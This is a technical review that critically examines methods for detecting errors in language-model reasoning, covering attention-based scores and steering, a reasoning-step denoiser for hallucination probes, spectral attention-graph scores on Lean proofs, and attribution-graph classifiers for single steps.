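The semantic scores measure whether the answer attends to the right content. A stronger model, such as GPT-5, first marks spans of the reasoning as good (constraints and correct steps, for example) or bad (miscalculations and misleading branches). One pair of scores covers the 10% of reasoning tokens that receive the most attention from the answer, and measures how much of this attention falls on good and on bad spans. Another pair does something similar for the answer's key tokens, such as the final number.

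Two more scores check whether the first and last 5% of the reasoning each receive about 8% of the attention. Chen and colleagues group these with the semantic scores, but computing them requires no labels.

To use the label-based scores on a new trace, someone would first have to ask another model which steps are wrong, and that would already mostly answer whether the reasoning is sound. Chen and colleagues mention the cost of these labels and possible errors in them as limitations. The geometric scores could work without labels, but someone would still have to choose a layer and a cut-off.

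### Steering towards the pattern

Chen and colleagues use the scores to choose training examples for activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal vectors while it generates text. In the simplest version, researchers average these vectors over correct solutions and over wrong ones, then subtract the wrong-solution average from the correct-solution average. Adding the difference should push the model towards whatever the correct solutions have in common.

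The researchers started with 875 correct and 875 wrong solutions. They dropped the 20% of correct solutions with the lowest combined scores and the 20% of wrong solutions with the highest, leaving 700 of each. For comparison, they used ordinary steering with 700 of each chosen at random. Qwen3-4B-Thinking made too few mistakes on GSM8K, so GPT-5 wrote another 200 wrong solutions for it.

Accuracy rose in all 27 combinations of three models, three benchmarks and three steering methods. The largest gain was 2.6 points, from 85.8% to 88.4%, for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K, but ordinary steering with the same method reached 87.5%. The average gain was 1.8 points, of which ordinary steering accounts for 0.9.

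The next table shows where the gain came from, using the simplest steering method with the same model and benchmark.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 85.8% |
| Ordinary steering | 86.7% |
| Both groups of scores, steering only the answer | 86.6% |
| Semantic scores only | 87.3% |
| Geometric scores only | 87.6% |
| Both groups of scores | 88.1% |

Steering only the answer gained 0.8 points, while steering the reasoning as well gained 2.3. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better reasoning rather than from how the answer uses it.

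The geometric scores alone did slightly better than the semantic ones alone, by about four problems out of 1,319, and by about three for Qwen3-4B-Thinking (92.7% and 92.5%). This is encouraging for scores that need only attention, but the differences are small. Ordinary steering also uses one vector throughout, while the new method uses separate vectors for the reasoning and the answer. Without a control that uses separate vectors but randomly chosen solutions, it is impossible to tell how much either group of scores adds.

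Chen and colleagues also applied their selection to the same 700 pairs that ordinary steering used, which left 560. The results were about as good as with ordinary steering or slightly better. The selection may therefore help a little, but some of the gain in the main results could come from starting with a larger pool of pairs.

### Evidence in the opposite direction

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RFS-Guard*, studied the same kind of attention and found that more focus can be a sign of error. For each step of the answer, their routing focus score adds up the attention to reasoning steps on the same content. In 158 wrong solutions that two models gave to mathematics problems, the answer steps that a judge model had marked as wrong scored higher than the correct ones.

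Liu and colleagues suggest that an answer which closely follows similar reasoning steps only paraphrases them, when it should check them against the problem. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' claim that attention to key steps is a good sign, but Liu and colleagues compared steps within wrong solutions, while Chen and colleagues compared right solutions with wrong ones. An answer step that copies a miscalculation would probably attend strongly to it, so strong attention would indicate copying, whether the copied step is right or wrong.

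Liu and colleagues tested their detector on whole answers. It uses the similarity between internal vectors, instead of the judge model, to choose related steps, and it follows attention through several intermediate steps. On mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.61 to 0.64 across four models, which was better than all 12 competing methods but still weak. The yes-or-no judgements of Chen and colleagues' annotators correspond to an AUROC of about 0.91 in the random sample. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differ, but it gives reason to doubt that an automatic score would match the annotators.

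### Using attention to remove irrelevant steps

Attention from the final answer may be more useful for finding the relevant parts of a reasoning trace than for judging whether they are sound. Long traces contain a lot of redundant text. In *Think Clearly*, Choi, Lee and colleagues found that attention in these traces was widely scattered, especially when the answer was wrong, and that removing redundant reasoning improved performance.

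Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Denoiser*, remove such text before a separate detector looks for hallucination. They count an answer as hallucinated if a judge model, Qwen3-32B, did not grade it as correct. Their main detector is a probe, a small classifier that they train on labelled examples to predict from the model's internal vectors whether the answer is wrong.

The method first divides the trace into steps at paragraph breaks and at words such as "Wait" and "However". Each step's score is the total attention from the last answer token to the step's tokens, averaged over the heads of the final layer. Because the score is a total, a long step can score higher than a short one by having more tokens.

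They then use these scores to train a filter. In each training trace, roughly the top 20–25% of steps serve as examples of informative text, and an equal share from the bottom serve as examples of noise. The language model stays fixed while a small network learns to transform its internal vectors for the steps so that informative steps lie close together, and noisy steps lie far from them and from each other.

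The filter does not use attention when it processes a new trace. The network converts each step's vector, and the program measures the distance from the converted vector to its 15th-nearest neighbour in the same trace. The program always removes the 70% of steps with the largest distances and passes the rest to the detector.

To check whether attention tracks relevance, Fang and colleagues labelled 4,355 steps that Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME problems. They found that 27% were informative, 24% were irrelevant, and 49% repeated something that a later step expressed better. Informative steps received an average attention score of 0.0065, compared with 0.0033 for repetitive steps and 0.0021 for irrelevant ones. The finished filter correctly classified 86% of the steps as informative or noisy (repetitive or irrelevant), while calling every step noisy would have been correct for 73%.

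### Detection with and without the filter

The main tests use four sets of questions. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The mathematics set has 560 problems from MATH500 and two editions of AIME, CodeElo has 408 programming problems, and MultiHopQA has 1,000 questions that require combining several facts. A quarter of each set was reserved for testing. The table gives the probe's AUROC for Qwen3-8B. The versions that remove steps each remove 70% of them.

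| Steps given to the probe | TruthfulQA | Mathematics | CodeElo | MultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.828 | 0.778 |
| Learned filter | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.872 | 0.829 |
| Lowest-attention steps removed | 0.850 | 0.836 | 0.851 | 0.795 |
| Highest-attention steps removed | 0.572 | 0.528 | 0.611 | 0.506 |
| Earliest steps removed | 0.775 | 0.757 | 0.791 | 0.743 |

The learned filter raised the AUROC by 0.05 on average, and by 0.07 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Removing steps by their raw attention scores achieved about half of the gain for Qwen3-8B. Attention is informative here, since removing the highest-scoring steps brought the probe's performance close to chance. Position alone does not explain the result, because keeping only the last 30% of the trace was worse than keeping all of it.

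The choice of answer token made little difference to the probe, unless it was the first. On TruthfulQA, training the filter on the average attention of all answer tokens gave almost the same AUROC as using the last token. However, one existing method for selecting steps did slightly better than the new filter with this probe (0.873 compared with 0.864), so attention is not the only useful signal.

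The gains were larger for a detector that learns without correctness labels. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.686 to 0.873. On GSM8K it rose from 0.601 to 0.910, while the probe's rose from 0.875 to 0.924.

A higher AUROC didn't guarantee a good cut-off. On TruthfulQA, the filter raised the probe's accuracy from 66.6% to 71.1%. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed equally wide bell curves, an AUROC of 0.864 would allow an accuracy of about 78%, even with equal numbers of each. The cut-off was therefore probably poorly placed.

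The filter also doesn't distinguish correct steps from wrong ones, because a step counts as informative if it supports the final answer, even a wrong one. In one 84-step trace about a tetrahedron, Qwen3-8B made an arithmetic error. The probe gave the answer a hallucination score of 0.41 with the full trace and 0.86 after the filter removed 70% of the steps. The filter made the error easier to detect, but the probe, which was trained on labelled answers, classified the answer as wrong.

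## Treating attention as a graph to judge proofs

The scores described so far add up attention or saliency between chosen parts of a text, such as the answer and the reasoning. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, January 2026, later accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML) instead treats all the attention in a layer as one network, with tokens as points and attention weights as links. It tests whether this network differs when a model reads a valid proof rather than an invalid one.

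Treating attention as a graph slightly predates Noël's work. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) trained a classifier on ten numbers from the graph of each head in every layer, whereas Noël compares a single number from one layer with a threshold.

### From attention to a graph

Suppose a text has four tokens, and one layer has these invented attention weights after averaging over its heads.

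| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 | To token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| From token 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | – |
| From token 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | – |
| From token 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Attention has a direction, but the method needs links without one. It therefore averages the two directions:

W(i, j) = (A(i, j) + A(j, i)) / 2

The causal mask always makes one of the two directions zero, so each link is half the attention weight in the other direction. Tokens 1 and 2 have a link of 0.3, and so do tokens 3 and 4. The four links between the two pairs are weaker, at 0.05 or 0.1.

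The next step is to form the graph Laplacian, L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each token's links. A token's attention to itself appears in both D and W and cancels out. In the example, every token's links to the others add up to 0.45:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.45 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
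| 4 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.30 | 0.45 |

The Laplacian is useful because it measures how much a set of numbers varies along the links. If each token i has a number x(i), then

xᵀLx = Σ W(i, j) · (x(i) − x(j))², summed over all pairs of tokens

This is small when strongly linked tokens have similar numbers. The eigenvectors of L are patterns of numbers over the tokens, and the eigenvalue of each pattern is its variation when its squares add up to 1. The example has four:

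| Pattern over tokens 1 to 4 | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 0 |
| ½, ½, −½, −½ | 0.3 |
| ½, −½, −½, ½ | 0.7 |
| ½, −½, ½, −½ | 0.8 |

The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, because a pattern with the same value at every token has no variation across links. The second smallest, λ₂, is the Fiedler value, which measures how well connected the graph is. Here it is 0.3. Its pattern separates tokens 1 and 2 from tokens 3 and 4, and the weights of the four links between the pairs add up to 0.3. If the attention from tokens 3 and 4 to tokens 1 and 2 were zero, the graph would split into two pieces and the Fiedler value would be 0.

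### The high-frequency energy ratio

The Fiedler value depends only on attention. The high-frequency energy ratio (HFER), the best metric for most of the models, also uses the hidden states, which are the token vectors in that layer. It measures how much those vectors differ between tokens that attend to each other.

The program splits the hidden states into the patterns above, just as one can split a sound into low and high frequencies. Patterns with small eigenvalues count as low frequencies, and HFER is the share of the total energy in the upper half:

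HFER = Σ ‖x̂(m)‖² for m > N/2, divided by Σ ‖x̂(m)‖² for all m

Here N is the number of tokens and x̂(m) is the amount of pattern m in the hidden states. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers per token, but this example uses one. If the four tokens have the values 5, 5, 1 and 1, the constant pattern has an energy of 36 and the second pattern has 16. The upper two patterns have no energy, so HFER is 0. If the same values are reordered to 5, 1, 5 and 1, strongly linked tokens have different values, so the energy of 16 moves to the highest pattern and HFER becomes 16/52, or 0.31.

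Noël expects valid reasoning to give a low HFER and a high Fiedler value because such reasoning should combine information coherently. This is a hypothesis, and the mathematics does not imply that a wrong lemma must make linked tokens less alike.

Two other metrics are spectral entropy and smoothness. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the energy is spread over the patterns. Smoothness is 1 minus the ratio of the hidden states' variation along the links to the largest possible variation.

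Some of the published values can't come from these formulas. Smoothness has to lie between 0 and 1, but the reported group averages range from −0.144 to 1.012. The Fiedler value λ₂ can't exceed 0.5 · N / (N − 1) for a text of N tokens, because no later token attends to the last one, so the last token's links add up to at most 0.5. For 100 tokens the limit is 0.505. The reported average for human-written proofs in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B is 0.547, which would require texts of fewer than 12 tokens. The documentation of the software package *spectral trust*, which implements the method, gives typical values of about 1.0, so the program probably uses a different version of the Laplacian. The groups may still differ as reported, but anyone who follows the printed formulas will get different numbers and need different thresholds.

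### Three accuracies for the same method

Noël uses proofs from MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems in formal languages. The proofs are in Lean, a language with a program that checks every step. The test set has 154 valid proofs written by people and 300 invalid ones written by language models. Noël runs each finished proof through seven open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the score describes how a model processes a text, whether or not it wrote that text.

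Noël reports accuracy under three protocols.

| Protocol | Choice of threshold | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | On the same 454 proofs that the accuracy covers | 85.9% to 95.6% |
| Nested cross-validation | On four fifths of the proofs, along with the metric and layer, then tested on the remaining fifth, in rotation | 82.8% to 85.9% |
| Held-out test | On a validation set of one fifth, then tested once on another fifth | 73.6% to 83.5% |

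The tuned figures are the least reliable guide to performance on new proofs. Five metrics and up to 32 layers give as many as 160 combinations per model, and the accuracy of the best one on these proofs will somewhat overstate its accuracy on new ones. Nested cross-validation avoids this by measuring accuracy on proofs that weren't used to choose the settings.

Noël attributes the gap to calibration rather than overfitting, arguing that a classifier with only one parameter, the threshold, can't overfit much. Noël therefore treats nested cross-validation as the worst case, in which the user has no labelled examples of the kind of proof in question. But nested cross-validation uses about 360 such examples in each round. In a separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, calibrating HFER on only 50 examples gave 91.8% accuracy, compared with 85.9% under nested cross-validation. It is hard to see why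 seven times as many examples should give a worse result.

Overfitting doesn't seem to explain the whole gap either. Many combinations of metric and layer separate the groups almost equally well, and moving the threshold by 10% changes accuracy by less than 2.5 points. More likely, the protocols used different labels, as the next part explains.

The held-out test has only 91 proofs, so an accuracy of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88%. This uncertainty may explain why the held-out results are mostly lower than the nested ones, especially if all seven models were tested on the same 91 proofs. The held-out test also sets the threshold on fewer examples. Mistral-7B, the weakest model in this test, reached 73.6% accuracy, compared with the 66% that calling every proof invalid would achieve on the original set.

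### Changing labels to match the score

The tuned results use what Noël calls corrected labels. Lean sometimes rejects a proof for reasons unrelated to logic, such as a time limit or a missing library. Noël inspected the proofs that were labelled invalid but accepted by the score, concluded that most were mathematically sound, and counted these "reclaimed" proofs as valid.

The attention-based score accepted 51 rejected proofs for Llama-3.2-1B, 51 for Phi-3.5-mini, 39 for Llama-3.1-8B and 33 for Qwen2.5-7B. These proofs count as valid in the answer key for the model whose score accepted them, so each model has its own key. At least 18 proofs are valid in the key for Llama-3.2-1B and invalid in the key for Qwen2.5-7B, although a proof's validity can't depend on which model reads it.

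This relabelling heavily favours the method, because it can turn errors into successes but never the reverse. A score that accepted proofs by coin toss would accept about 77 of the 154 valid proofs and 150 of the 300 invalid ones, and so be right half the time. If the researcher then relabelled those 150 as valid, the score would be right on about 377 of the 454 proofs, or 83%. A careful researcher would not relabel invalid proofs, so the result depends on how strict the inspection was.

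For Llama-3.1-8B, counting the 39 relabelled proofs as errors, as they were originally, lowers the tuned accuracy from 94.1% to 85.5%, close to the nested result of 85.9%. Noël doesn't specify which labels the nested and held-out results use, but if they are the original ones, relabelling could account for most of the gap.

Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect reference test. In discrepancy analysis, they give a further test only to the patients on whom the two tests disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that experts typically advise against this because it biases the estimates. Relabelling proofs is even more one-sided because it covers only one of the two kinds of disagreement.

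### The audit of 51 proofs

Two raters sorted 51 reclaimed proofs by the reason Lean had rejected them. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Reason for rejection | Proofs |
|---|---|
| Semantically valid, with minor structural issues | 19 |
| Environment or missing imports | 14 |
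| Time or computing limit | 7 |
| Incomplete, with the model admitting failure | 7 |
| Syntax or software version | 4 |

Noël counts the top two rows (33 proofs, or 65%) as logically structured proofs that failed on technical grounds. In a summary for general readers, Noël goes further and writes that the method was right when it disagreed with proof checkers. The audit doesn't support this for the other 18 proofs, and the seven incomplete ones are hard to call valid. If these are the same 51 proofs that moved to the valid group for Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, the corrected labels contain at least seven mistakes, all in the method's favour.

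A proof that Lean rejects for a technical reason may still contain a wrong step. If an import is missing, for example, Lean may stop before it reaches that step. Adding the import, allowing more time and rerunning Lean would settle many of these cases without human judgement.

The paper's main example is a proof that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The statement is true, but Lean ran out of time on the proof. The proof is a single command, norm_num, which tells Lean to do the arithmetic, so it contains hardly any reasoning for an attention pattern to reflect.

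The audit partly explains why Lean rejected these proofs. It can't show that the score identifies sound proofs among those Lean rejected, because the raters did not examine any proofs that both Lean and the score rejected. If 65% of those also failed on technical grounds, the score would have added no information about which rejected proofs were sound.

Noël introduces the term "Platonic validity" for logical coherence, whether or not Lean accepts the proof, and argues that the score tracks it. But the paper also describes invalid proofs with a low HFER as "confidently wrong". A proof that Lean rejects but the score classifies as valid could therefore be either a coherent proof or a confident mistake by the model, and only an independent check of the proof can show which it is.

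### Human authors and model authors

Another problem with the original labels is that people wrote all the valid proofs and language models wrote all the invalid ones. A score that only separated human from machine proofs would therefore be right every time. The two groups may differ in length, formatting and choice of commands, regardless of whether the proofs are valid.

The results fit this explanation well. For Llama-3.1-8B, 156 of 160 combinations of metric and layer differ significantly between the groups, after correction for multiple comparisons. Noël takes this as evidence that the phenomenon is widespread, but one would also expect it if the texts differ in many superficial ways. The difference is already very large in the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine the tokens. If the score measured whether the argument is valid, the difference should grow as the model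 processes the text, but in Llama-3.2-1B, Cohen's d for HFER is 3.00 in the first layer and 2.66 in the last (ignoring the sign).

The metrics react to changes in wording that don't affect whether an argument is valid, such as a switch from active to passive voice. *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (2025) compared active with passive sentences and found large, systematic differences in the Fiedler value across three model families. According to the documentation of *spectral trust*, the value falls to zero in Microsoft's Phi-4 when the model processes certain passive sentences with complex noun phrases.

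Noël rules out proof length as an explanation because accuracy was between 91% and 98% in each of five length groups. These figures are hard to judge without knowing the share of valid proofs in each group. If nearly all the very short proofs were valid, accepting them all would also give high accuracy in that group.

### Two controls for authorship

The better control damages the logic of human-written proofs, so authorship stays the same. Noël made 40 altered versions of valid proofs by deleting steps or substituting incorrect lemmas. In the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, average HFER rose from 0.331 for the valid proofs to 0.378 for the altered ones (d = 1.10). The other three metrics also changed significantly, both in the last layer and in an earlier one.

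This is evidence that the score responds to something other than who wrote the proof. But damaging the logic produces only about 40% of the difference seen in the main comparison, where the invalid proofs average 0.450 in the same layer. The rest could come from authorship or from worse mistakes in the model-written proofs. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 1.10 would mean an AUROC of about 0.78 and an accuracy of 71% on equal numbers of valid and altered proofs.

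The broken logic also may not have caused the change. The 40 altered proofs were compared with all 154 originals, but comparing each with its own original would have been cleaner. For example, the altered proofs may come from longer originals, because a one-line proof has no step to delete. Deleting a line or inserting an unsuitable lemma also makes a text less predictable. Testing edits that kept the proofs valid, such as renaming variables or swapping in another lemma that works, would have shown how much editing alone raises HFER.

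The other control uses only model-written proofs that Lean had rejected. Noël compared 16 reclaimed proofs with 16 randomly chosen ones that had genuine logical errors. Only the Fiedler value in the last layer separated the two groups significantly (p = 0.002, d = 1.30). Noël calls this result suggestive and notes the small sample.

The way the 16 valid proofs were chosen is a bigger weakness than their number. A proof was reclaimed only if it had already been classified as valid by its score, so this group was bound to resemble valid proofs on at least one spectral metric. Any spectral difference found afterwards is partly a result of that selection. Given this, it is a little surprising that HFER, the preferred metric for most of the models, did not separate the valid proofs from the invalid ones. A fair test would have people judge a random sample of model-written proofs without seeing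 the scores, then compare the valid proofs with the invalid ones.

### Longer proofs and ordinary language

The score is weakest on the proofs with the most reasoning. Noël grouped the proofs by their number of tactics (commands that tell Lean how to proceed) and calculated d for Llama-3.1-8B in each group.

| Tactics in the proof | Proofs | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 6.69 |
| 2 to 3 | 69 | 3.29 |
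| 4 to 6 | 72 | 2.09 |
| 7 or more | 206 | 1.31 |

All four values are large by convention, but the last one, which covers nearly half of the proofs, corresponds to an accuracy of only about 74%, assuming equal-sized groups and normally distributed scores. Elsewhere, the paper suggests that the signal is stronger for complex reasoning, because the score classified all 12 olympiad-level proofs correctly.

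Chains of thought are usually in ordinary language, where the signal is much weaker. When Noël tested Llama-3.2-1B on 227 informal solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, Cohen's d fell from 3.02 to 0.78. The best metric also changed, from HFER to the Fiedler value in layer 14, so a user who had calibrated on formal proofs would have used the wrong metric.

On 227 solutions, accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 76.6% for always choosing the more common class, a difference of one solution. Noël also tested a balanced set of 106 solutions, where guessing gives 50%, and reached 68.4%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 77%. The score therefore contains some information about informal reasoning, but too little to be useful when one class is three times as common as the other.

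The threshold beat a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, which reached 74.5% on the full set. The paper presents this as a success, but the random forest did worse than always giving the same answer, so beating it shows very little. The paper's limitations section is more cautious, restricting the claims to formal proofs in Lean and excluding unstructured text. This restriction matters when comparing the threshold with the other scores in this literature, which researchers developed on ordinary chains of thought.

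Even for formal proofs, a threshold chosen for one model fails on another, and the best metric depends on architectural features such as sliding-window attention and mixture-of-experts.

### Choosing among sixteen proofs

The most convincing result comes from a practical test in which Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 proofs for each problem and each score was used to select one of them. The table gives each score's AUROC and the share of problems for which the selected proof was successful.

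| Score used to choose | Success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.4% | – |
| Log-probability | 29.8% | 0.979 |
| Token entropy | 30.4% | 0.971 |
| HFER | 34.2% | 0.962 |
| HFER and log-probability together | 37.1% | 0.988 |

Log-probability measures how probable the proof's text is under the model, and token entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction of each next token is. Neither requires a graph. HFER beat token entropy by 3.8 points and log-probability by 4.4, or about 21 problems if the test covered the whole benchmark. With Phi-3.5-mini, HFER scored 37.8% and log-probability 31.2%, a difference of 6.6 points.

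Authorship can't explain this result, because all the candidates for a problem have the same author. If Lean decided which proofs succeeded, as is usual for this benchmark, relabelling can't explain it either. The gain from combining the two scores suggests that HFER contains information that log-probability lacks.

HFER chose better proofs despite its lower AUROC. Noël suggests this is because HFER penalises fluent proofs that make no sense, which log-probability misses. A more general reason is that AUROC can compare proofs of different problems, while the selection only compares proofs of the same problem. A score that is high for every proof of an easy problem and low for every proof of a hard one can have an excellent AUROC, because most valid proofs belong to easy problems. It can still be useless for choosing among 16 attempts at the same problem.

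The AUROCs may not have been computed on these attempts. HFER has the same value, 0.962, in a comparison with trained classifiers. One of those classifiers was trained on 363 labelled proofs, the number in four fifths of the original set. If the values in the table come from that set, then plain log-probability separates valid human proofs from invalid model-written ones better than HFER does, and high accuracy on that set would be weak evidence for anything specific to the attention graph.

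A user with Lean can check all 16 candidates and keep any that pass, which solves at least as many problems as checking only the one selected by HFER. Ranking by HFER saves time when each check is slow. It would be more valuable for informal proofs, which Lean can't check, but the reranking test did not include any.

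## Attribution graphs and a trained classifier for single steps

Noël's score covers a whole proof, so it can't show which step went wrong. Zhao and colleagues, who gave a talk on their method at ICLR 2026, classify each step of a chain of thought separately, using a trained classifier instead of a single threshold. The classifier's input is a graph of how learned features inside the model influence each other. All their experiments use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose solutions are simpler than those of reasoning models and don't involve searching or backtracking.

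### Replacing feed-forward blocks with transcoders

In each transformer layer, a feed-forward block comes after attention and transforms each token's vector separately. Its neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a wider network, called a transcoder, to imitate each block with only a few active units at a time:

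z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

output = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here x is the vector that enters the block, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and z holds the activations of the transcoder's features. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the real block's, plus a penalty on the activations that keeps most of them at zero. Many features have a recognisable meaning. One feature in the small model GPT-2 responds mainly to Polish surnames. When the researchers inspected 50 random features of another model, they found a clear pattern in 41.

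Zhao and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of Llama's 32 layers on 10 billion tokens. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 largest activations for each token. They then replaced the feed-forward blocks with the transcoders.

The imitation is imperfect. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate kind of transcoder in an 18-layer model. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts, although the test excluded easy predictions. To study a particular prompt, they add back what the transcoders missed as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. Zhao and colleagues' graphs also contain error nodes.

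### Building a graph, and where attention enters

The other nodes of an attribution graph are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. The link from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s → t) is how much the input to t rises for each unit of s. If s has an activation of 3.0 and w is 0.2, s adds 0.6 to the input of t.

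Like the saliency score, this multiplies a value by a gradient. But the researchers hold the attention weights and the normalisation of vectors fixed, which makes the direct effects between features linear, so the product is exact within this simplified model rather than a tangent-line estimate. It describes the original model less reliably. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features to test their graphs, their predictions of the effects were reasonably accurate a few layers later but much less accurate many layers later.

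A feature at one token can influence a feature at another only through attention heads, so w includes the attention weight between the two tokens as a factor. If the only head connecting them has an attention weight of 0.5, the contribution in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

Because these weights are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to a particular token. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" the first time. Similarly, if a model takes the wrong number from a question, the graph can show that number's influence but not why the model attended to it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath,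 Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added such explanations to the graphs, but Zhao and colleagues don't use them.

### Labelling the steps

Zhao and colleagues needed both a label for each step and the model's internal state at that step. Existing sets of labelled reasoning contain only text, so the researchers had Llama write new solutions to three kinds of problem. The Boolean problems combine True and False with "and", "or" and "not". The arithmetic problems combine single-digit numbers by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Both kinds have 3, 5, 7 or 10 operators, with up to 10,000 expressions for each number of operators. The third set consists of GSM8K's test problems.

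A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, judged every step. For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, the researchers also asked the smaller model to write out the simplified expression after each step, and a program compared its value with that of the original. They kept a step only if the larger model and the program agreed on its label.

They also discarded every step after the first wrong one. In one Boolean solution, the model dropped a pair of parentheses in step 2 and then evaluated the resulting wrong expression correctly. It is unclear whether such later steps should count as right, and most disagreements between human annotators were about such steps.

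This rule suits simple solutions better than long traces in which a model corrects itself. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) instead look for the step after which the model's attempts to continue almost never reach the right answer. That step may not be the first false one.

The final sets contain few errors:

| Set | Steps | Wrong steps |
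|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% |

The agreement rule probably removed most of the errors from the first two sets. Judging by its published accuracy, the model should have answered about 3,900 Boolean problems wrongly, and each of those solutions should contain a wrong step, but the Boolean set has only about 250. The arithmetic set has about 1,900 wrong steps for about 9,250 wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule tends to remove ambiguous errors, so the results for these two sets mostly concern clear-cut mistakes.

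GSM8K has the opposite problem, because the judge may have rejected many correct steps. The model answered 24% of the 1,319 problems wrongly, or about 319, but the set has about 577 steps labeled wrong, with at most one per solution. At least 258 of them must therefore come from solutions that reached the right answer. Some of these solutions may really contain a mistake, but 258 is about a quarter of all the right answers, which seems high for fairly easy problems.

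### From a graph to a classifier

Zhao and colleagues build each graph at the last token of a step. They trace influence back from up to ten likely next tokens, through at most 4,096 features, and keep the nodes and links that account for about 80% of the total. They then take three groups of measurements:

- Overall statistics, such as the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token and the entropy of the model's prediction.
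- Node statistics, such as the average and maximum activation, the influence of the error nodes and the number of active features in each layer.
- The shape of the graph, such as its density (the share of possible links that exist) and the length of the shortest path from an input token to the output.

The classifier uses gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It can learn combinations, such as few links and one very active feature, that a threshold on a single number would miss, but it needs many more labelled steps than a threshold does.

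### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

The table compares the classifier with the best of ten baselines on each measure. The last two columns give the share of correct steps that a method flags when it catches 95% of the wrong ones.

| Set | AUROC, best baseline | AUROC, graph classifier | Correct steps flagged, best baseline | Correct steps flagged, graph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 58.81% | 75.87% | 88.42% | 79.17% |
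| Arithmetic | 76.45% | 92.47% | 63.33% | 37.09% |
| GSM8K | 62.55% | 70.17% | 86.34% | 79.61% |

The graph classifier outperforms the other methods in every comparison, and its results are by far the best on arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues suggest that correct calculations follow very similar internal paths, which makes deviations easy to detect. The Boolean result is less certain because a test set with a fifth of the steps has only about 50 wrong ones. The 95% confidence interval for its AUROC is roughly 68% to 84%.

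The choice of classifier matters less than one might expect. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, reached 76.4% on Boolean steps, 89.5% on arithmetic and 73.8% on GSM8K. It beat gradient boosting on two of the three sets.

On arithmetic and GSM8K, the baseline with the best AUROC was the energy score, which uses only the model's raw scores for the next token and needs no training. Two other baselines, probes trained on the model's hidden states averaged over the step, reached only 53% to 56%. The graph measurements look very good next to these probes, since logistic regression gets 89.5% on arithmetic with graph measurements and 54.22% with hidden states.

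However, the probes may have been unusually weak. For Boolean steps and GSM8K, they worked best on the token embeddings, which the model has not yet processed. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the hidden state of the first step predicted whether the whole reasoning would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.787 for one model and 0.686 for another. The task is different, but the result shows that hidden states can contain more information about errors than these baselines extracted. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) also detects wrong steps from hidden states, using a more elaborate method that generally beats a linear probe.

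*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to single lines of code written by Gemma-2-2B, a smaller open-weight model. The AUROC was 79.89% for Python, 72.21% for C++ and 68.06% for Java, compared with 51% to 59% for the best baselines. When set to catch 95% of the wrong lines, the method still flagged 78% to 81% of the correct ones.

### What a flagged step is worth

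Suppose a user runs the classifier on 1,000 GSM8K steps, of which 66 are wrong. At the setting that catches 95% of errors, it flags 63 of the wrong steps and 744 of the 934 correct ones. Only 7.8% of the flagged steps are wrong, compared with 6.6% of all steps, so checking a flagged step is only slightly more likely to find an error than checking one at random. The user saves some work by skipping the other 193 steps, of which about three are wrong.

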